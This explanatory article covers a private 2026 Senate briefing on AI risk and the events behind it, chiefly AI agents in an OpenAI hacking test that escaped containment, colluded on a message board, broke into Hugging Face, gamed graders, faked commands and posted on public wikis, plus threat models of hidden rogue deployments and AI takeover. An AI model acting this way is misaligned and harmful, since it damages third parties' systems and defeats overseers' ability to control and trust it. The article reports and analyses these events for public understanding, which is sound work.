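# Bernie Sanders's private Senate briefing on the dangers of AI, September 2026

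## The briefing and what is known of it

On 16 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, held a private briefing at the Capitol in Washington on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). He had invited senators of both parties and announced three speakers: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Two months earlier, AI models that OpenAI was testing had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In the week before the briefing, the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from the AI developer Anthropic. Because the briefing was private, most of what is publicly known about it comes from Sanders's letter of invitation, which a reporter saw in advance, and from remarks that Hinton and Tegmark made afterwards.

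*Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, made the plan for the briefing public on 9 September. According to the letter, the briefing would run from 4 to 5 p.m. on Capitol Hill.

### The host and the speakers

Sanders sits with the Democrats in the Senate and has twice sought their nomination for president. The senators he invited would have known his position on AI, because on 3 September he had announced legislation to pause the development of more capable AI until stated conditions are met and to permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

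Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind current AI. Journalists routinely call him the "godfather of AI". He left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the technology's dangers. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%. Researchers class extinction as an existential risk, a term that also covers permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future, such as people surviving but losing all say over their affairs for good.

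Tegmark had addressed senators before. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) introduced himself as a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and as co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, by Common Dreams' count.

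Cotra, who studies AI safety, had the most direct link to the summer's events. She was one of the independent researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face; METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published the investigation on 26 August. The attackers were AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software, websites or other tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. In a July interview with the news programme Democracy Now!, Tegmark went further, describing systems that "have goals on their own" and go out to pursue them. The usual definition does not require an agent to have its own goals. An agent may work only towards the goal its user typed in and still take steps the user did not foresee.

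No AI company had a place on the programme. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted the absence of speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with the Senate's 2023 AI forums, which included technology executives. It also described the three speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. That seems right commercially but is otherwise too generous. Tegmark leads an organisation that campaigns for such rules, and Hinton and Cotra had both warned publicly that AI could escape human control, so senators would have had to look elsewhere for the opposing case.

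The AI companies were absent from the hour-long briefing, but they had other ways to reach lawmakers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI wrote to a number of congressional offices on 9 September, the day news of the briefing broke, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also met lawmakers in Washington in July.

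### The invitation and its "recent incident"

Sanders sent his invitation as a Dear Colleague letter. Members of Congress send these letters to many or all of their fellow members, usually to invite them to an event or ask them to support a bill. The letters have no legal force, and nobody has to answer them.

Curi quoted three passages. In the first, Sanders told the other senators that AI had been getting "enormous attention" in recent weeks "for obvious reasons", and pointed them to Coxon's post on X. In the second, he wrote that Congress "needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue" (his capitals). In the third, he said the purpose of the meeting was to discuss "this recent incident and the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity".

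It is not entirely clear which incident he meant. Curi's account ties the letter to Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had quit Anthropic believing that neither company took the dangers seriously, and who had suggested a pause as a possible solution. If the third passage followed closely on the first, "this" would naturally refer to the resignation. The Next Web instead took the incident to be the attack on Hugging Face.

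Both readings have some support. "Incident" is a more usual word for a computer attack than for a resignation. Semafor, another news outlet, reported that Sanders's briefing would follow "recent AI security incidents", which fits the attack but not Coxon's resignation. However, the attack was two months old by then, whereas Coxon's post was that week's news and the only event that Curi reports Sanders as citing. The wording of the letter therefore favours Coxon, although the guest list suggests the attack, because Cotra's particular qualification was that she had investigated it and Coxon was not among the speakers. Whichever Sanders meant, senators who came would most likely have heard about the Hugging Face attack.

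The quoted passages also do not spell out the "extraordinary dangers", but the talk in Washington that week gives a fair idea of them. LaCasse described a growing concern among lawmakers about developers losing control of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Losing control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

The phrase "loss of control" covers a wide range of severity. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano on 10 September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If an agent evades its operators for a weekend before they shut it down, the failure is serious but they have recovered from it. Christiano meant the kind from which nobody recovers, and only that kind is an existential risk.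 A person could also use a perfectly obedient AI system to do catastrophic harm without anyone losing control of it.

### Why Sanders held a briefing

A hearing is a formal session of a congressional committee. The Senate's standing rules require the committee to announce a hearing, usually at least a week ahead, to hold it in public unless members vote to close it on one of a few listed grounds, and to keep a transcript or recording. The committee can put witnesses under oath and compel them to attend with a subpoena, a legally binding summons. It normally publishes the record afterwards.

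A briefing is an informal session in which experts inform members of Congress. Any senator can arrange one and invite anyone to it. The speakers do not testify under oath, nobody keeps an official record, and the senators do not vote. The informality can help with a subject as technical as AI, because a senator can ask an elementary question without it appearing on the news. The Next Web noted that a private meeting also removes some of the pressure to perform for cameras. But outsiders cannot check what a speaker claimed, and nobody can later hold a senator to what he or she said in reply.

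Several outlets blurred the distinction between a hearing and a briefing. Common Dreams, for example, wrote that Sanders would convene a "bipartisan hearing", then called the same event a "briefing" two paragraphs later. "Hearing" was wrong because Sanders issued his invitation as an individual senator, not on behalf of a committee. He called the meeting a private briefing himself. LaCasse's "closed-door session" is also accurate.

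Sanders's position in the Senate also limited his choice. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an article for *The Guardian*, he describes himself as the ranking member of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and mentions an inquiry into AI that he undertook in that role. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority side, with staff, a platform and the ability to publish findings. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which hearings the committee holds. Senate rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing that the majority has scheduled, but do not let the ranking member open a hearing that the chair does not want. With Republicans in the majority in 2026, Sanders could not have put Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra before his committee on his own authority. Nothing in the reporting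 suggests that he asked the chair for a hearing.

Sanders needed nobody's permission for the briefing, but Congress's formal powers depend closely on which party has the majority. LaCasse also reports two plans from that month that relied on those powers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face, and set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions. House Democrats were preparing a special committee on AI with subpoena power, to be set up only if they won back the chamber in the November elections.

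Still, a private briefing was a change for Sanders. In November 2025 he and Hinton discussed AI before an audience at Georgetown University in Washington, which Combs (2025) covered for the newspaper *The National* in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*. In April 2026 he held a public panel with Tegmark and other scientists from the United States and China. He complained there that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. The foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft noted that the audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists. Two of the three September speakers had therefore already made their case in public alongside Sanders, but not to an audience of senators. Sanders was repeating his April complaint directly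 to his Senate colleagues when he wrote "SERIOUS" in capitals.

### What is confirmed about the session

The briefing took place, and Hinton was one of the experts who spoke. Ma (2026), in the *Fortune* article *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that lawmakers met behind closed doors and that Hinton told journalists at the Capitol afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Greek for "artificial intelligence"), published in the Greek edition of HuffPost, gives the remark as "one year perhaps". The "perhaps" matters because Hinton was making an off-the-cuff guess and gave no calculation to support it.

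Tegmark very likely attended, since he gave an interview about the mood in Washington three days later. The only evidence that Cotra attended is the announcement. No attendance list or transcript has come to light to show how many senators came or whether any were Republicans. Reporters kept using the word "bipartisan" after the briefing, but it originally described the invitation, so it doesn't show whether Republicans attended.

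One Republican, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, is named in coverage of the briefing, but this is not evidence that he attended. An automatically generated summary at the head of Fourlis's article says that Hinton proposed a law on shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI and that Paul objected, as if the two had argued in person. Paul's objection that week came on the Senate floor the day before the briefing, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He was blocking an attempt by another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, to pass a "kill switch" bill without a vote. It would also be odd for Hinton to propose such a law, since he told CNN the same week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run.

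Only one detail of what was said at the briefing has been reported, and it comes from a speaker. In an interview with *The Atlantic* on 24 September, which Ma summarises, Hinton said that a comparison between regulating AI and the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had resonated with the lawmakers. The FDA is the federal agency that requires companies to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The comparison would probably appeal to legislators because they already know the FDA and can follow the analogy without understanding neural networks. But a speaker is not the best judge of how his audience responded, and Hinton did not say which lawmakers had found the comparison persuasive or whether any of them had promised anything.

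Tegmark used the same comparison. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, published by Fox Business on 19 September, reports that he wants an "FDA for AI" and thinks concern about the technology is finally breaking through in Washington. The shared comparison makes it more credible that the FDA featured prominently in the briefing, although only Hinton places it there. Tegmark's optimism is weaker evidence of what the briefing achieved. He has worked for years to bring about the change of mood he describes, and Cirrone's article discusses the briefing alongside a conference that featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, the right-wing media host and former adviser to President Trump. Bannon is not a senator, and Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported their agreement on the evening of 15 September,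 before Hinton spoke to the Senate.

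## The events that led to the briefing

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of how well AI models can hack. Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets, including material for testing models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research prototype that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

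### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI turned off some of the models' usual safeguards, because it could learn little about a model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack. Safety depended instead on the test environment, which OpenAI had designed to keep the models off the internet.

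The models ran as tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in a technical report of 26 August that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Agents that made no progress by the intended route looked for ways to cheat. They improvised a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and on 8 July some of them reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems.

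Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of source code. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, using login details left exposed on the internet.

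Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in publicly three days later. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own models were responsible. An alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems started the investigation that revealed this. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, told Hugging Face and stopped the test.

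OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. In late May, one of its teams saw agents in training using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff closed the gaps they had found and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet the next day.

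The public learned this in stages. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable pre-release model", and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate but flattering, since the discovery came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added the four other accounts and explained that the unnamed model was a prototype. In an August talk at the Black Hat security conference, it disclosed that agents in training had been using unauthorised message boards since May. In its report of 26 August, it reviewed the warning signs from May to July and conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

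### The independent investigation

A second report, by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, came out on the same day. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe having unusually good access on terms that OpenAI largely set.

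The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Most of the records appeared to lack a small part of the agent's activity, and some seemed to break off early. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details before publication. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

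They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, often on the grounds that it would help the other agents. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the rest.

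The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July account of the motive, which was that the models broke in to get the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that counts as a correct answer. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that grader. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their stolen answers and passed.

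The investigators could not run the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. Their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They do not know why a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, at the height of the attack. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to sift it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

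Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, relayed a complaint from Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The comparison is fair as far as powers are concerned, because METR had none and depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this had influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did deserves a good deal of trust, and it rests on records that they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI to explain why the models behaved this way and whether other models would.

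METR has since also asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The websites found in September

Nine days after the two reports, Reuters revealed an episode that neither had covered. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, described more than 15,000 edits by AI agents to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. From May, the agents had used the site to swap tips on cheating at their tasks and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

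Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits by searching the web. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the edits for weeks without disclosing them. OpenAI replied that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Four people also told Reuters that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation, which the company denied.

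On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators had each found traces on more than 10 further websites, with counts as high as 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and link shorteners belonging to two universities. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), most finds were a handful of posts, and volunteers could not trace most of the newest sites to any company. By 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. It promised a framework for reporting such events.

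Reuters judged the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking, and that seems right for most of it. In one of the more serious cases, agents used access keys that people had left exposed online to query an FBI database, which holds public crime statistics, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites*. She also reports that researchers think these agents were separate from the Hugging Face attackers, because they had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from anything. They apparently had permission only to read it. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other sites, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. He put the responsibility on "the people and organizations behind" the machine.

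### Failed containment or poor security

One reading of the summer is that developers can no longer contain their most capable systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could not guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent a repeat. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one.

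The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test with inadequate security, and that better engineering will prevent the next escape. OpenAI leans towards this view, attributing the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Its remedies begin with stricter network controls but also include closer monitoring and changes to how it trains models.

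There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented this attack. Its staff had found the message board and the takeover of an internal service before the attack began. The models also lacked the protections on OpenAI's commercial products. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives customers, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen accepts that the failure was foreseeable but does not find that reassuring. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), Branch blames a series of choices by the company and concludes that companies should not make such choices alone.

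But OpenAI had already tried an engineering fix. Its repairs of 5 and 6 July held for about two days before agents found previously unknown flaws. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring at this scale, since applying it crudely to 700 attackers leaves seven. Seven agents might achieve little, because the attack depended on hundreds of them pooling their discoveries, but OpenAI's figure does not establish that.

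The trouble began outside hacking tests. On 8 May an agent in training, told to fill in a spreadsheet from files it could not open, tried to break through the block on internet access. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this sort of behaviour, and that it became more common during one training run. The agents on the German wiki were apparently answering research questions. Other developers have had similar problems. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, about a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its models had also left test environments and entered real computer systems. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from several major developers, including escapes, faked results and actions against users' intentions.

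Much therefore depends on whether companies can spot bad behaviour early, whatever its cause. OpenAI plans to have AI models read the written reasoning of the agents it tests. Kahn doubts this will work, because Greenblatt found that the AI analysis in the METR investigation was "often missing key details". That seems too pessimistic about the July attack, because the agents involved wrote openly about cheating, and flagging one such agent is much easier than reconstructing a week of activity by 1,200 of them. Kahn's doubt is more reasonable for future models, which, as Greenblatt pointed out, may not reason in plain language.

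The security explanation accounts well for how far the attack got, but less well for why agents tried to get round their restrictions while filling in spreadsheets or looking up statistics. "Cannot contain" is an overstatement if it means that people could no longer stop the agents, because Hugging Face shut them out and OpenAI stopped the test on the day it understood what they had done. The larger question behind the speakers' warnings is whether people could still stop more capable systems.

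In a letter of 31 July, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice at the time. Senator Hawley's questions to Altman followed in September.

### Warnings from inside the companies

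On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

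The letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. An employee could sign it and still oppose the pause Sanders proposed five weeks later.

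The companies did not contest the letter, which some of their own leaders had signed. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some training over the summer while they improved their safeguards. Anthropic also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for companies to slow down together.

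OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post on 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. On 8 September OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki favoured both voluntary restraint and binding rules for all companies, but he also argued that researchers will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. A company can use that argument to justify building more powerful AI while warning about the race to build it.

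On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

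Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, though not fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he wanted a coordinated slowdown and suggested that it might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

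Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that concern rises with seniority. He said the companies were carrying on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

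Anthropic did not rebut any of this directly. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. Hubinger could still be right even if all of that is true, because the best safeguards in the industry may not be good enough.

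Critics suspected that the warnings were hype. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported their view that such warnings raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that favours the biggest firms. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. But the charge fits Coxon poorly, because he told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before he would have gained ownership of his Anthropic shares. It also doesn't help a company attract investors when a senior researcher says it has no plan for its central safety problem.

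The three researchers' sincerity does not make their forecasts accurate, though. They were reporting what they and their colleagues believe, and an outsider cannot check a figure like Hubinger's. Their statements are better evidence that the companies have not solved alignment, which they are in a position to know. Hubinger and Marks agreed on this with Pachocki, who works for their main competitor.

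Sanders took up Coxon's post at once. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. The article also relayed a complaint from Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. News of Sanders's private briefing broke the same day.

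## The speakers' case that AI could escape human control

Before the briefing, Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra had explained in public why they think people could lose control of AI. They may have put the case differently to the senators. Their interviews, talks and essays share a four-step argument, although each speaker stresses a different part of it.

The argument starts from how developers make AI. Engineers choose the rules an ordinary program follows, but the developer of a frontier model sets up a huge neural network and lets an automatic process adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output scores well. Nobody writes the model's goals into it, and nobody can yet reliably read them from the numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post on the July attack, says such training may produce a system that "wants" to succeed at its current task, to repeat whatever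 helped it succeed before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely. Those aims overlap with what the developer intended but don't match it exactly, much as a student who wants good marks will usually learn the subject but may sometimes cheat.

Almost any goal gives an AI agent a reason to keep running and to gain control over its surroundings, even if the agent has no malice or survival instinct. An agent told to raise money for a charity can't raise any once it is shut off, and it could raise more if it had access to more bank accounts. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims.

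The speakers add that AI's capabilities are rising fast, so an agent that would fail to escape today might succeed in a few years. They also say that no known method guarantees that a model's goals are the ones its developers wanted. If all of this is right, developers could build systems that outmatch people before they know how to make those systems safe. The argument does not include a date or a probability, and the speakers' own estimates of both differ.

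### Hinton's subgoals

Hinton puts most weight on the intermediate aims, which he calls subgoals. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI systems "will very quickly develop two subgoals", to stay alive and to get more control, Fortune (2025) reported. When he left Google in May 2023, his "nightmare scenario", according to Fortune (2023), was that a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin might give robots the ability to create their own subgoals. By 2025 his argument no longer depended on a bad actor, because companies were selling agents that break a task into steps on their own.

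At the Georgetown event with Sanders in November 2025, Hinton compared AI systems to politicians, who start out wanting to do good and soon find that they need more control to do it. The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, also reports that he does not expect an off switch to protect people, because an AI system much more persuasive than they are could talk its operator out of using the switch, without hacking anything or controlling a robot.

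The July attack supports half of Hinton's argument. The agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter because access helped them towards their goal. But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that some volunteered to end their runs early for the benefit of the group, so Hinton's claim that "any kind of agentic AI will try to stay alive" is too broad. Staying in operation is useful to an agent only if it serves the agent's goal, and many of these agents had taken on the group's goals as well as their own. A group whose members will sacrifice themselves could still be harder to shut down than one agent protecting itself.

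Hinton's best-known estimate is a rough one. In a 2025 television interview he gave a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Broadband Breakfast gives the same range as his odds of AI wiping out humanity. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of another interview, reports that he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%. These are three different events, since an AI system that took control might leave people alive, and people could recover from a catastrophe. Hinton probably means that disaster is unlikely but far from negligible. In the television interview he called the number a "wild guess", and the only range he thought nearly all experts would accept was between 1% and 99%.

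### Tegmark and the "FDA for AI"

Tegmark bases his argument on intelligence itself. In the July Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he invited viewers to visit a zoo and ask which species is in the cages, because "it tends to be the smarter species that dominates". The comparison leaves out motive. People cage and displace animals to meet needs that evolution gave humans, but an AI system has no such history. Tegmark needs something like Hinton's subgoals to explain why a smarter system would try to take control.

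He also argues that the change could be sudden, because once AI can do everything as well as an educated person, it can also do AI research. Each model could then build a better one with little human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Tegmark wants a "red line" forbidding it. In a paper, he and his co-authors scored GPT-4 as 27% of the way to human-level ability and GPT-5 as 57%, but these scores do not show how long the remaining 43% will take.

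At Sanders's panel in April 2026 he said that the risk of civilisational collapse was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". He was talking about unregulated AI development, a condition that Hinton did not attach to his own figure. Some of the gap between their estimates may therefore come from that condition rather than from a disagreement about AI.

Tegmark's proposed "FDA for AI" would shift the burden of proof to companies, which could not release a new system until they had shown that it met safety standards. He points to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and led governments to tighten their rules. He expects that companies facing such a test would compete on safety.

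A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during an internal test. But drug companies need the FDA's permission before they first try a new drug on people, and an AI regulator could likewise require approval before dangerous tests. Deciding what a company must show to get approval would be harder. Drug trials can count the patients who recover and those who are harmed, but AI developers have no agreed test to show that a model will never seek control in circumstances nobody has tried. A strict regulator might therefore have to refuse every application for the most powerful systems, which Tegmark would probably welcome.

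Critics often say the real FDA is too cautious. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that an FDA-style system hands too much power to very risk-averse people. It quotes Henry Miller and David Henderson of the Hoover Institution, who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests to protect himself. Delay does cause harm, and it would also hold back AI that could help find new medicines. But if Tegmark is right about superintelligence, nobody could withdraw it the way a regulator can withdraw a bad drug.

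### Cotra's route to a takeover

Cotra's account is the most specific of the three. In her August essay on the attack, which Platformer quotes at length, a group of agents inside an AI company sets up a "rogue deployment", meaning they keep running on the company's computers without its staff knowing. They draw in newer and more capable models and weaken the systems that might detect them. Meanwhile the company hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group in effect controls how the company builds its next models. By then governments and armies may depend on those models, and the group could seize power by force.

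She wrote that frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then. She also wrote that the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. That is a judgement about the agents' behaviour, including their numbers, cooperation and deceit, not a probability. One of her reasons was that in about 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. Most of these were small and fairly obvious trials, and the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not a person.

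In a post that Platformer also quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that the agents had already taken the first step inside OpenAI, where they had gained administrator access. He doubted that they had taken it. So far there is evidence that the agents could have set up a lasting hidden deployment, but not that they did.

In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra put the chance of an "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of the year at 0.5%. She defined this as the existence of AI systems that no person or organisation controls and that could withstand even a determined effort by the US military to destroy them. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the same date, and thought it most likely that "nothing too crazy" would happen in 2026.

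Her older forecasts, now mainly of historical interest, gave progressively earlier dates, though for different milestones. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and from this put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Two years later she moved her median to about 2040, according to the website AI Prophecy Index. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025, she said she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any work that can be done from a computer "probably in the early 2030s".

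Her record over shorter periods is mixed. For 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast. But she expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

### What the percentages mean

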